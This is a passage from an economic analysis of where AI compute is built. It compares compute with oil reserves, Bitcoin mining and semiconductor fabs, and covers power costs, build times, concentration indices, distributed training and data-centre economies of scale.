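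The American advantage in speed may be shrinking, though. The analytics company SynMax used satellite images to check progress at US construction sites and found that about 40 per cent of the projects may be late, with major ones missing their deadlines by more than three months (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*). The companies deny that they are behind schedule.

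### Paying more for power to start sooner

Solar panels and batteries are another way to avoid the queue for a grid connection. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) tested whether these systems are worth their high cost. They divided the continental United States into 4,317 areas and designed power supplies in each for a training site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The options were a grid connection, gas turbines with diesel backup, and two versions of solar panels with batteries, one distributing alternating current and the other direct current. Each on-site system had to cover the full load in at least 99 per cent of hours, given the local weather and the power the chips draw in training.

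They then added the value of the compute lost before the site opens:

speed-adjusted cost = (capital cost + running cost + value of lost compute) / energy delivered

Each term is a discounted total over the life of the project. The value of lost compute is the number of chips times the idle hours times $2.40, a 2025 hourly rental price for an H100. A one-year delay for 100,000 chips therefore loses $2.1 billion of compute, or roughly 20 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity the site will use in its lifetime.

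Newkirk and colleagues assume a solar site takes two years. A gas plant takes about four years, mainly because of the wait for turbines, and a grid connection takes two and a half to five years depending on the region. Before they count the compute lost while waiting for power, grid electricity is usually cheapest. In West Texas, for instance, the direct-current solar system supplies electricity at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while industrial users in Houston pay 5.5 cents for grid power. Opening a year earlier makes up nearly all of that difference.

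When lost compute is included, direct-current solar is cheapest in 85 per cent of locations and the grid in the other 15. If gas plants take only three years, solar is cheapest in 55 per cent, gas in 35 and the grid in 9. In the median location, solar beats the grid as long as an H100-hour is worth more than $1.61. Rentals averaged well above that in mid-October 2026, at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

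But this method counts the full rental value of the chips as lost, which probably exaggerates the cost of waiting. It puts the cost of a one-year delay at about $16 million per megawatt, compared with $5.4 million in the Carnegie model, even though H100 chips rent for about a quarter of the price of GB200s. The higher figure applies to a company whose chips have arrived and are sitting unused. A company that can delay its chip order or install the chips elsewhere loses much less. Since chips usually arrive late in construction, the Carnegie approach seems more realistic for most new sites.

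The build times are uncertain too. Newkirk and colleagues lacked systematic data on how long large users wait for a grid connection, so they estimated it from the queues for power plants. They also assume that developers can find hundreds or thousands of acres for solar panels without delay and can buy direct-current equipment, some of which isn't yet on the market.

The study covers only the United States, but if solar sites can open in two years, a sunny country with a congested grid could match American build times by paying more for electricity. The wait for power would then depend more on permits and land than on the state of the national grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues name Australia and Spain as places where solar power with batteries could compete with gas turbines.

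### Capital and home base

Few companies can afford to build at the current pace. In *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, Arnold (2026) expects the 14 largest listed data-centre operators to invest close to $750 billion in 2026, up from just under $450 billion in 2025. American hyperscalers have paid for much of their share with profits from their existing businesses. Morgan Stanley predicted that these companies' own cash would cover about half of the $2.9 trillion it expected the industry to spend on data centres through 2029.

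Cheap capital lowers the cost of compute. Suppose IT equipment makes up 80 per cent of a site's cost and lasts four years, while the rest lasts fifteen. If investors require a return of 6 per cent, each $100 invested has to bring in about $25 a year. At 10 per cent, it has to bring in about $28, or 11 per cent more. A new company in a country with high interest rates would therefore find it hard to match a hyperscaler's prices, even with the same chips and equally fast permits.

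However, this advantage belongs to the company, not the place. Microsoft can spend its cheap capital in Finland as easily as in Ohio, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues use the same 6 per cent for all ten countries. Cheap capital therefore helps explain why American companies own so much of the world's compute, but it explains why the chips are in the United States only if those companies prefer to build at home.

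American companies seem to prefer building at home. If they own about 80 per cent of the world's AI compute, and 72 per cent of the world total is in the United States, they keep roughly nine tenths of their chips there. GovAI lists the country's large data-centre industry among its advantages, along with cheaper energy and a more suitable natural environment. A company building in the United States can also choose among fifty states with different rules on permits and on-site power. But neither GovAI nor the Carnegie paper estimates how much a home base matters, and the same pattern could result from export controls or from customers who want their data kept in the United States.

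Companies' preferences matter more now that private money pays for a larger share of AI supercomputers. Epoch research described in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* found that companies owned 40 per cent of AI supercomputers in 2019 and now own 80 per cent. Governments usually put the supercomputers they fund in their own country, which helped Germany, Japan and France when public research budgets paid for more of the machines. Companies have no obligation to build in their own country, and most of the largest buyers are American.

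Current data-centre construction is similarly concentrated. The Americas had 17 gigawatts of capacity under construction in September 2025, 74 per cent of the world total, according to BloombergNEF figures quoted by Archdesk, a construction software company. Asia and the Pacific had 3.2 gigawatts, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa had 2.9. These figures cover all data centres, so the Americas' share for AI alone may be higher.

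### Early customers

In the Carnegie model, demand affects a site's value more than location does. Five per cent more revenue adds 8.5 per cent to a site's value, while moving from the United States to the UAE adds only 3.5 per cent. A US site could earn that extra 5 per cent at the same hourly price by keeping its chips busy 73.5 per cent of the time instead of 70. If being near American customers makes that possible, the extra revenue would outweigh the UAE's advantage, and even a one-year delay.

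Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume the same revenue in every country, so they don't test whether demand favours some countries over others. As a check, they compared what Google and Amazon charge for an older generation of Nvidia chips in different places. Most prices were within 10 per cent of each other, but those in South Korea were 23 per cent higher. If that premium lasted, it could make up for much of South Korea's slow construction. But the prices apply to inference and don't show how quickly a new site in each country would find customers.

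American sites probably find customers sooner, mainly because so many AI developers are in the United States. About 70 per cent of the most compute-intensive models since 2020 came from there, according to IFP. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented large amounts of compute from their investors Microsoft and Amazon, which could therefore build knowing that they already had a major customer. This fits Vernon's theory that producers of a new product stay near its first big market.

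Early demand is still linked less strongly to where compute is located than to who owns it. A developer in San Francisco can train a model in Texas or in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI has projects in both. Early customers clearly provide enough certainty to order chips and start construction before a competitor does. Governments elsewhere can try to create that certainty by becoming customers themselves. The UAE has begun to subsidise demand, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues say it isn't clear how much difference this will make.

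## Resource deposits: oil, and cheap power for compute

Once chips are no longer scarce, opening a data centre early will be worth less and running costs will matter more. Compute might then move towards countries with cheap electricity, much as oil companies go where the oil is. How far it moves depends on how much a good site lowers the cost of production. A good oil site can save most of that cost compared with a bad one, whereas halving the price of electricity lowers the cost of compute by about 4 per cent at recent hardware prices.

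### How geology places oil production

More than 90 per cent of proven oil reserves are in 15 countries, according to Ruta and Venables (2012), in *International Trade in Natural Resources*. They add that governments have little reason to use policy to relocate production, because the deposits can't be moved. Oil is also cheap to ship relative to its value. Countries exported about two thirds of the world's output in 2010, up from half in 1980.

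The cost of extracting oil differs greatly between fields. Oil from a large field on land may flow from a few simple wells, while deep-water oil needs floating platforms, and very heavy crude has to be heated or thinned before it will flow. In an invented example, a barrel costs $10 to extract at one field, $40 at another and $60 at a third, and the world needs all three. By Ricardo's rule the price has to reach $60, so the owner of the cheapest field earns a rent of $50 a barrel. If demand falls and the $60 field closes, the price drops to $40 and the rent to $30, but the cheapest field keeps producing.

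The table compares each country's share of crude reserves at the end of 2024 with its share of crude output in 2025. The reserve figures are estimates by OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, as reported in Shafaq News' *Iraq ranks fourth globally in proven oil reserves, OPEC data shows* (2026). The output shares come from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026).

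| Country | Share of reserves | Share of crude output |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 19.4% | 1.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | 17.1% | 11.3% |
| Iran | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| Iraq | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Kuwait | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| Russia | 5.1% | 11.8% |
| Libya | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| United States | 2.9% | 15.8% |
| Nigeria | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The concentration index for reserves is about 1,100. Canada, the fourth-largest producer, is missing from the ten because OPEC leaves out most of its oil sands, and including them would lower the index somewhat. For crude output the index is about 720. It rises to 855 if output includes natural gas liquids such as propane and ethane, because the United States produces half of those, which raises its share of the total to 20.9 per cent.

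Oil is the usual example of a resource that a few countries control, but its production is much less concentrated than that of AI compute, which scores between 5,300 and 5,900 for concentration. Compute is this concentrated even though it does not come from natural deposits.

### Why cheap oil does not supply the whole world

Saudi Arabia, Iran, Iraq, the UAE and Kuwait have 53 per cent of the world's oil reserves, including much of the cheapest oil, but they produced only 28 per cent of its crude in 2025. If they supplied everyone, in proportion to their reserves, the index for output would be about 2,280.

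One reason is that they hold oil back. Saudi Arabia produced 9.3 million barrels a day in 2025 but could have produced 11.6 million, according to *UAE's exit from OPEC+ reduced the group's share of crude oil production* (2026), an analysis by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The UAE produced 3.4 million out of a possible 4.2 million. Both had agreed to cut output along with other members of OPEC+, a larger group that includes Russia.

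Cuts like this can be profitable because drivers and factories can't quickly switch away from oil. Ruta and Venables cite estimates that a 1 per cent rise in the oil price reduces demand by only 0.05 to 0.3 per cent in the short run. At 0.1 per cent, cutting world oil supply by 1 per cent would raise the price by about 10 per cent. The higher price keeps expensive fields in other countries open.

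Oil left in the ground can also be sold later. Suppose an owner earns a rent of $50 a barrel and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Selling now and investing the money is better only if next year's rent will be below $52.50. If competing owners all make this calculation, the rent should rise at the rate of interest. Economists call this the Hotelling rule. A data-centre owner has no such reason to wait, because nobody can store an unused chip-hour.

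Other cheap oil stays in the ground for political reasons. The Strauss Center's *Above-Ground Obstacles to Production* lists unstable governments, attacks on pipelines, corruption, a lack of infrastructure, and rules that force foreign companies to use local suppliers. These obstacles matter most for deposits that are difficult to develop, which need large upfront investments and techniques that only a few companies have mastered.

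Venezuela has the world's largest oil reserves, but much of the oil is very heavy and expensive to extract (MUFG, *The World's Largest Oil Reserve-to-Production Ratio (R/P)*, 2026). Griffin, Gupte and colleagues, in *Venezuela* (2026), also blame geopolitics, civil unrest and underinvestment for the country's low output. Crude output fell from 2.7 million barrels a day in 2015 to 0.6 million in 2021, and had recovered to only 1.1 million by 2025.

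A country's oil reserves are a poor guide to how much oil it produces. Our World in Data (2025) defines the reserves-to-production ratio as the time that reserves would last at the current rate of production. The ratio is almost 780 years for Venezuela and about nine for the United States. The United States still produces more oil than any other country, because companies keep proving new reserves as they use up the old ones.

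Buyers also have reason to pay more for oil from countries such as Brazil or Norway rather than depend on the Gulf, where oil is cheaper but supply can be cut off. In 2025, 34 per cent of the world's crude oil trade passed through the Strait of Hormuz (World Economic Forum, 2026). War closed the strait to most shipping in late February 2026. Saudi Arabia and the UAE sent some of their oil through pipelines to ports outside the Gulf, but their neighbours had no comparable route.

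### How shale changed the map

Geologists long knew that some American shale contained oil, but the rock is so dense that very little of the oil flowed into a well. In the 2000s companies combined drilling sideways through the shale layer with pumping in water and sand under high pressure to crack the rock and hold the cracks open. Oil that had been too expensive to extract became worth drilling for.

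American oil production, including natural gas liquids, rose from 12.8 million barrels a day in 2015 to 21.1 million in 2025. The increase equals 93 per cent of the growth in world output over those years, and it helped turn the United States from a large net importer of oil into a net exporter. The Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico alone produced 6.6 million barrels of crude a day in 2025, more than Canada, according to Enerdata. OPEC+ dates from 2016, when exporters responded to the fall in prices that shale had largely caused.

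Shale did not spread oil production more evenly. By the Energy Institute's figures, the concentration index for all oil output has risen by a quarter since 2015, from about 680. Other countries have shale, but the United States also had the drilling companies, equipment and pipelines. Argentina, which has large shale deposits, has more than doubled its output since 2015 but still produces only 1.4 per cent of the world's oil.

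Better technology has also raised estimates of how much oil can be recovered from older deposits. The UAE raised its estimate of its reserves from about 99 billion barrels to 111 billion in 2021, and to 120 billion by the end of 2025. Zawya attributes this to new discoveries and to drilling methods that recover more of the oil in each field. World reserves grew by 7.3 billion barrels in 2025, to 1.573 trillion, and the UAE's latest increase was nearly as large (BB.LV's *Oil Exists* (2026)). Large gains in China and losses in Iraq made up much of the rest of the global change.

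Solar panels with batteries could similarly make it practical to run data centers in sunny places with congested grids. As with shale, countries that already have the companies and capital may gain the most.

### What compute's deposit would be

Very large data centres do best where cheap power, plentiful water and fast fibre-optic cables are all available, according to Van de Graaf (2025) in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*. Cool weather also helps. These conditions are compute's closest equivalent to an oil field, but most of them only weakly influence where companies build.

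Land is rarely a problem. The campus that OpenAI and its partners plan in Abu Dhabi would use five gigawatts, as much as five nuclear reactors produce, and cover ten square miles. That is a lot of land in a city but not much compared with farms or mines.

Water causes more local conflict. In Arizona, people have fought over whether scarce water should go to households or to technology companies. But two thirds of the data centres built in the United States since 2022 are in regions already short of water, so shortage has evidently not deterred builders. Most of AI's water use is at the power stations that supply the data centres, and those stations may be elsewhere.

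Norway and Iceland advertise their cold climates because cold air reduces the energy needed for cooling. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, this saving is only 0.6 per cent of a site's value.

Electricity is the strongest candidate. Data centres of all kinds use only about 1.5 per cent of the world's supply, and Van de Graaf reports that AI accounts for less than a tenth of the growth in demand expected this decade. But data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and about a quarter of Virginia's. Dublin's grid operator stopped accepting new projects in 2022 unless they could generate their own power, and Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019, though it now allows efficient ones.

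So electricity is like the barley in Weber's example. A small data centre can buy it almost anywhere, but a gigawatt campus needs more than most places have to spare. It also needs firm power, meaning power available at every hour, because its owner wants the chips to run day and night. A remote hydroelectric dam with few customers is a good source, as is a gas field without a pipeline.

A country can't build an oil field, but it can build a power supply if it accepts the cost and the delay.

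### Made, not found

Some writers nevertheless treat compute as the new oil. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives four reasons: compute is valuable to both the economy and the military, a few countries have most of it, governments can control who gets it, and it is scarce. The United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941 and now restricts China's access to AI chips. As evidence of scarcity, IAPS points out that Nvidia's best GPU costs three times as much as its best GPU did five years earlier, after adjusting for inflation.

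These are good reasons to think that compute gives a country power, but not that natural deposits determine where it is produced. IAPS explains the American lead by the huge cost of new data centres and by export controls on China, neither of which has anything to do with deposits. The essay also compares compute to steelmaking capacity, which is a better comparison because people have to build both.

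Kuwait's oil will stay in Kuwait whatever other countries offer, but a company planning a data centre can build it in whichever country offers the best permits, taxes and power. Governments therefore have a strong incentive to compete for compute production, an incentive that Ruta and Venables find largely absent in oil.

AI compute is also less permanently tied to a location than oil production. An oil field can produce for decades, but operators replace AI chips after about four years and could put the next ones somewhere else. They often won't, because the building and the grid connection last much longer than the chips. Still, a country has to keep attracting new investment to maintain its share of compute.

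The supply of compute can also respond more easily than the supply of commodities such as oil. In Fally and Sayre's model, each commodity needs a particular natural resource, and labour is a poor substitute for it. If the largest exporter stops exporting, other producers can replace its output only at a much higher cost, so prices jump. Losing the largest producer of compute would be very disruptive today because chips are scarce. With enough chips, though, other countries could build replacement capacity for little more than the original cost.

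Compute also differs from oil in who gets the profit. Oil rent goes to the owner of the deposit, usually the state. Most of the unusual profit in compute comes from the shortage of chips and goes to the companies that design them or bought them early. A company that moves its chips to another country takes this profit with it. A site with cheap electricity can earn resource rent only on what it saves on electricity, and a simple calculation shows that this is small.

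### What cheap power saves

Suppose that each chip costs $40,000 to install, including its share of the server, network and building, and runs without a break for four years, or 35,040 hours. With cooling and other equipment, it draws 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leaving out finance and staff, an hour of compute costs

capital: $40,000 / 35,040 = $1.142

power: 1.4 × $0.075 = $0.105

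total: $1.247

Power is about 8 per cent of the total. The table repeats the calculation for other electricity prices.

| Price per kWh | Power cost per chip-hour | Total per chip-hour | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0.000 | $1.142 | −8.4% |
| 3.75 cents | $0.053 | $1.194 | −4.2% |
| 5.5 cents | $0.077 | $1.219 | −2.2% |
| 7.5 cents | $0.105 | $1.247 | – |
| 15 cents | $0.210 | $1.352 | +8.4% |
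| 27 cents | $0.378 | $1.520 | +21.9% |

Moving from the $60 oil field to the $10 one cuts the cost of a barrel by 83 per cent, whereas moving a data centre to a place with free electricity would cut the cost of a chip-hour by 8 per cent. Under the delivered-cost formula, a site with half-price power loses its advantage once distance and borders add more than 4.4 per cent to the buyer's cost.

The electricity assumptions are realistic for an Nvidia H100. Newkirk and colleagues modelled a training site that draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and the table includes their prices for grid power in Houston (5.5 cents) and solar power in West Texas (27 cents).

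Newer chips need more electricity. The Carnegie figures for Nvidia's GB200 imply roughly 2.6 kilowatts per chip. But GB200s also cost more, and at about $73,000 per installed chip, power would again be 8 per cent of the total. If the installed cost were still $40,000, power would make up about 14 per cent, and halving its price would save 7 per cent.

Most of the costs that the calculation leaves out would reduce power's share of the total. Interest and staff add to the total without using more electricity. Idle time raises the cost of each useful hour, and also reduces power's share if idle chips draw little power. When chips are busy only 70 per cent of the time, capital costs $1.63 per useful hour and power's share falls to as little as 6 per cent.

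A 4 per cent saving can still decide where a company builds if the sites are otherwise equal. Halving the price of electricity would save a 100-megawatt site about $33 million a year, which few operators in a competitive market would ignore. Power's share of the cost would grow if hardware became cheaper.

### Bitcoin mining as a test case

Bitcoin mining shows how computing spreads when electricity is most of the running cost and distance hardly matters. Miners use specialised chips to make trillions of guesses at a number, and the first to find a valid one receives new bitcoins. The reward is the same everywhere, the machines exchange very little data, and no customer is waiting for an answer. Miners can also stop for a few hours and lose only the income from those hours.

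*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 miners earned a little over $30 a day for each petahash per second, a unit of guessing speed. If a fairly modern set of machines needs 20 kilowatts to reach that speed, it uses 480 kilowatt-hours a day. That electricity costs $36 at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the owner should switch the machines off, but at half that price it costs $18 and the machines make money. An H100, by contrast, recently rented for about 26 times the cost of its power.

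The best-known map of Bitcoin mining comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), which collects location data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their rewards. Its country shares are rough because the participating pools have covered only 32 to 38 per cent of the network. The CCAF estimated that China had about 46 per cent of mining in April 2021. The Chinese government banned mining that June, and by August the country's reported share was zero (Forkast's *U.S. leads in Bitcoin mining as China's share drops to zero*).

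Many of the machines went abroad. The American share of the network rose from 10.6 per cent in January 2021 to 21.8 per cent in June and 35.4 per cent in August, more than double its level in April (Mathis, 2021, *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*). The ban was only one cause, since American mining was already growing faster than the rest of the network before the crackdown. The Cambridge figures imply that the whole network was about a fifth smaller in August 2021 than in January, but that by January 2022 it was a quarter larger than a year earlier.

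China's reported share of zero was wrong or didn't last. By January 2022 its share was back up to 21.1 per cent, which Cambridge Judge Business School attributes to covert mining. The United States had 37.8 per cent.

The Cambridge map ends there. Philpot's industry estimates for mid-2026, which use a different method, put the United States at 36.7 per cent, Russia at 17.2, China at 12.2 and Paraguay at 4.7, followed by the UAE, Oman, Canada and Ethiopia at 2 to 3 per cent each. The concentration index is about 1,850, which is higher than for oil but about a third of the figure for AI compute.

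Cheap power attracts cryptocurrency miners. Over the past year, mining grew by 26 per cent in Paraguay and 35 per cent in Ethiopia, thanks to large hydroelectric dams, and by 60 per cent in Laos. At the end of 2021, more than half of US mining was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, and Cambridge Judge Business School lists comparatively cheap electricity among the attractions. Other factors matter too. Venezuela has much unused energy but only about 0.6 per cent of the world's mining. Philpot blames weak legal protection for foreign investors, one of the problems also holding back the country's oil.

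Electricity does not seem to be the main reason AI compute is located where it is. If it were, Russia and Paraguay would probably have sizeable shares of AI compute, as they do of Bitcoin mining. Cheap power matters less for AI than for mining, partly because AI chips cost far more relative to the electricity they use, so leaving them idle is expensive. AI customers may also care about delay, reliability and the law that applies to their data. American export controls keep the best chips out of some countries where miners can operate freely.

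Cryptocurrency miners and AI companies compete for the same sites. Listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, and some expect to earn most of their 2026 revenue that way. American mining shrank by 8 per cent in one quarter, partly because owners were converting their sites. The AI companies are paying for land that already has a large power connection, which is now harder to get than cheap electricity.

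## Economies of scale: computer chips and data centres

According to the essay *The Geography of Compute*, Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel, yet its largest chip maker, TSMC, makes over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips (the kind that process data). The main reason is economies of scale. These are weaker for data centres. A large data centre can cost more than a chip factory, but a smaller one can produce compute almost as cheaply, so the world can support hundreds of them. If economies of scale were as strong for data centres as for chips, compute production would stay in a few places even after chips became plentiful.

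### Why so few places make advanced chips

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, in hundreds of steps. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on 12 facilities in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. Much of this money buys machines that come only in large units. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each costs more than $200 million, and ASML builds about forty a year.

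Suppose one machine can process 10,000 wafers a month and the next machine in the line 4,000. A plant that makes 20,000 wafers needs two of the first and five of the second, and all seven are always busy. A plant that makes 4,000 wafers needs one of each, and the first is idle 60 per cent of the time. With hundreds of steps, a plant has to be large before it uses its machines well. The OECD's *The chip landscape* puts the average plant for advanced logic at 72,000 wafers a month, compared with 47,000 for older kinds of logic. (These are 8-inch equivalents. Advanced plants use 12-inch wafers, and 72,000 corresponds to about 32,000 of those.)

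Chip makers also improve with practice, which economists call learning by doing. Dust and slightly uneven layers ruin many chips at first, and engineers find the causes by running more wafers through the plant. If a wafer costs $20,000 and has room for 60 large chips, each working chip costs $667 when half the chips work and $417 when 80 per cent do.

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) used data on memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and found that each doubling of a firm's cumulative output lowered its unit cost by about 20 per cent on average. At that rate, a firm that has made ten times as many chips as its rival has less than half the rival's unit cost. Firms also learned three times as much from their own output as from the same amount of output at another firm, which makes it hard for newcomers to catch up.

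But learning passed between firms in different countries as easily as between firms in the same country. Learning therefore better explains why few firms make chips than why few countries do. In most cases, little of this learning carried over to the next generation of chips, which gives rivals a chance to overtake. Intel was long the most advanced manufacturer, but it had trouble with a new process from around 2015, and TSMC passed it.

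TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, and it reached its scale by serving many customers, now more than 500. The Taiwanese government put about $100 million into the company when it started in 1987. The United States' share of world chip-making capacity fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to barely 12 per cent by the early 2020s. Government support strongly influenced where the industry grew, and scale and learning then helped to keep it there.

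Nearby suppliers give established chipmaking regions an advantage. A leading-edge plant needs regular servicing for its machines and a steady supply of very pure chemicals. Some of these chemicals can be shipped long distances; about half of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for printing circuits, comes from Japan. Repair crews are more useful nearby because an idle machine is so expensive. But suppliers will set up near a large enough customer. Arizona has attracted more than 70 expansions by semiconductor companies since 2020, including makers of equipment and materials.

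Shipping costs give chip makers almost no reason to be near their customers. A 12-inch wafer weighs about 130 grams, so at $20,000 a wafer, a kilogram of wafers is worth about $150,000. Air freight at $5 a kilogram would cost less than a dollar per wafer. TSMC sent the first chips it made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

Production can therefore be far from demand. American companies account for 57 per cent of the world's demand for wafers, but only about 10 per cent of foundry capacity is in the United States. Taiwan has 23 per cent of the capacity and 4 per cent of the demand. These figures come from the consultancy Yole Group, as reported in the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Semiconductor Foundry Landscape to Transform by 2030*.

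### How concentrated chip manufacture is

How concentrated the industry looks depends on which chips one counts. The table gives country shares and the concentration index for three definitions, with AI compute for comparison.

| What the figures count | Largest shares | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| All 12-inch wafer capacity, forecast for 2026 | China 25%, South Korea 23%, Taiwan 21%, Japan 12%, Americas 9% | About 1,900 |
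| Advanced logic (below 20 nanometres), September 2025 | Taiwan 45%, United States 24%, China 11%, South Korea 11% | About 2,900 |
| Advanced foundry capacity (16 nanometres or better), 2024 | Taiwan 66%, South Korea 11%, United States 10%, China 9% | About 4,700 |
| AI compute | United States 72–75%, China 10–15% | 5,300–5,900 |

The first row is a 2023 forecast by the industry association SEMI, and it leaves out older plants that use smaller wafers. The OECD's later count covers all wafer sizes and is reasonably consistent with the forecast. China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States had 87 per cent of world capacity in September 2025, so the index was at least 1,500.

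The OECD puts capacity for advanced logic chips at 1.55 million wafers a month in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. Kotasthane (2025), in *The Chip Landscape*, gives a figure of about 0.39 million for South Korea. The OECD counts 48 such plants, which at the average size makes a world total of about 3.5 million wafers a month. These figures are rough because the commercial data behind them are incomplete.

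The third row comes from TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024). It gives the United States a much smaller share because it counts only foundries, while the OECD also includes plants where Intel makes its own processors. For the newest chips, the index would be above 8,000 if nearly all of TSMC's 90 per cent share comes from Taiwan.

AI compute is therefore more concentrated than any of these groups except the newest chips. That would make sense if data centres had economies of scale like those of a leading-edge fab.

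### TSMC's move to Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020, as part of a $12 billion plan. By early December 2026, one plant was producing chips. It has run a 4-nanometre process in volume since late 2024, and Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it this year, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). (The nanometre figure names a generation of technology and does not measure any part of the chip.)

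Builders completed the shell of TSMC's second Arizona plant in 2025, but the company plans to start volume production of 3-nanometre chips there only in the second half of 2027. Workers first have to install the equipment and get the line to produce good chips consistently, and customers have to check their designs on it. TSMC had originally aimed for 2028 but brought the date forward because American customers pressed for it (Focus Taiwan, 2026). The third plant should get its equipment from September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026 and gave no production date. In Taiwan, it is already expanding 2-nanometre production.

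TSMC seems to have transferred what it learned in Taiwan to its first Phoenix plant well. The plant's share of working chips is comparable to that in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix, and Chen reports that the plant now adds to TSMC's profit.

Chips from TSMC's overseas plants still cost more. In July 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that chips from Arizona cost the company "more than 5% but less than 20%" extra compared with similar ones from Taiwan (Bloomberg's *Chips From TSMC’s US Plant Cost 5% to 20% More* (2025)). The difference in production cost may be larger. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives a gross margin of 67.7 per cent, so production costs were 32.3 per cent of revenue. According to AllMind's transcript, finance chief Wendell Huang expects new overseas plants to reduce the margin by 2 to 3 percentage points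 at first and 3 to 4 later. If those plants made a tenth of TSMC's output and sold it at Taiwanese prices, a 2 to 3 point reduction would mean their production costs were 65 to 100 per cent higher. The one-tenth share is an assumption, and part of the extra cost comes from plants that are not yet running at full capacity.

Buyers of AI chips would hardly notice the higher price. At $20,000 a wafer and 60 chips per wafer, manufacturing the logic costs about $330 per chip, or somewhat more after allowing for faulty ones. A 20 per cent increase would add about $70 to a chip that costs around $40,000 to install. The main obstacles to moving production are the time and capital required.

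The move will only gradually change where advanced chips are made. According to the OECD, the advanced-logic plants that companies are building or planning would add 0.62 million wafers a month in the United States, 0.47 million in Taiwan and about 0.52 million in the other leading countries. Taiwan would then have about 40 per cent of the total and the United States 29 per cent. The index would fall only from about 2,900 to around 2,700, because much of the new capacity goes to the second-largest producer. TrendForce, cited by SemiMedia, similarly forecasts that the United States will have 28 per cent of advanced capacity by 2030. For chips of all kinds, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) projects that the American share will rise from 10 per cent to 14 per cent by 2032.

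### Training and the need for many chips together

Data centres could have economies of scale at four levels: the cluster of chips that work on one job, the site, the region around it, and the firm. Economies at the cluster level come mostly from training.

Developers usually split a large model across many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results many times during each training step. These exchanges need extremely fast connections, so the chips sit in the same rack or building. Developers also run many copies of the model at once, each on different data. At the end of a step, the copies average the changes they have calculated, so they are identical when the next step starts. This second exchange happens less often and can cover longer distances.

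If a model has a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, one set of changes to them takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it between two sites takes 16 seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits a second. If each training step takes 20 seconds of calculation, waiting for the link makes training take up to 80 per cent longer. A link ten times as fast reduces the delay to 8 per cent. The sites can also exchange changes less often. With an exchange every 500 steps, the slower link adds only 16 seconds to 10,000 seconds of calculation.

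Google used the first approach in 2023, when it trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. It kept the frequent exchanges inside each group of chips and averaged the changes across groups after every step. Google's own network connected the data centres, and Google did not publish the distances between them.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the second approach in *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues, 2023). Eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training, and the resulting model was about as good. The models were small, with at most 400 million parameters. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. The run used only about a hundred chips at a time, so it is weak evidence on whether the largest runs would work across continents. Gemini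 is better evidence that a leading developer can use several sites, at least with fast links between them.

Most AI compute does not need a giant cluster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI groups at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest goes to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing which posts people see on social media. The leading developers use part of their compute to answer users and run small experiments. If a third of their compute goes to very large training runs, those runs need at most about 17 per cent of the world's AI compute.

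This share could grow, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. But more of their compute may go to inference as they gain users. Some newer training methods have models attempt many tasks and learn from the results, and these attempts can run at separate sites.

### What a larger site saves

Some of a site's costs, such as security, a minimum staff, permits and part of the power connection, hardly depend on its size. Their importance depends on how large they are relative to the site's other costs. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to install, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. With a 6 per cent return, equipment that lasts four years and buildings that last fifteen, this comes to about $8.7 billion a year. Electricity at 7.5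 cents per kilowatt-hour adds a little over $0.8 billion, for a total of around $9.6 billion.

Nearly all of these costs rise in proportion to size. Suppose that each site also has fixed costs of $30 million a year. (This figure is invented.)

| Size of site | Costs that grow with size, per year | Increase in unit cost from the fixed $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | $96 million | 31% |
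| 100 megawatts | $960 million | 3.1% |
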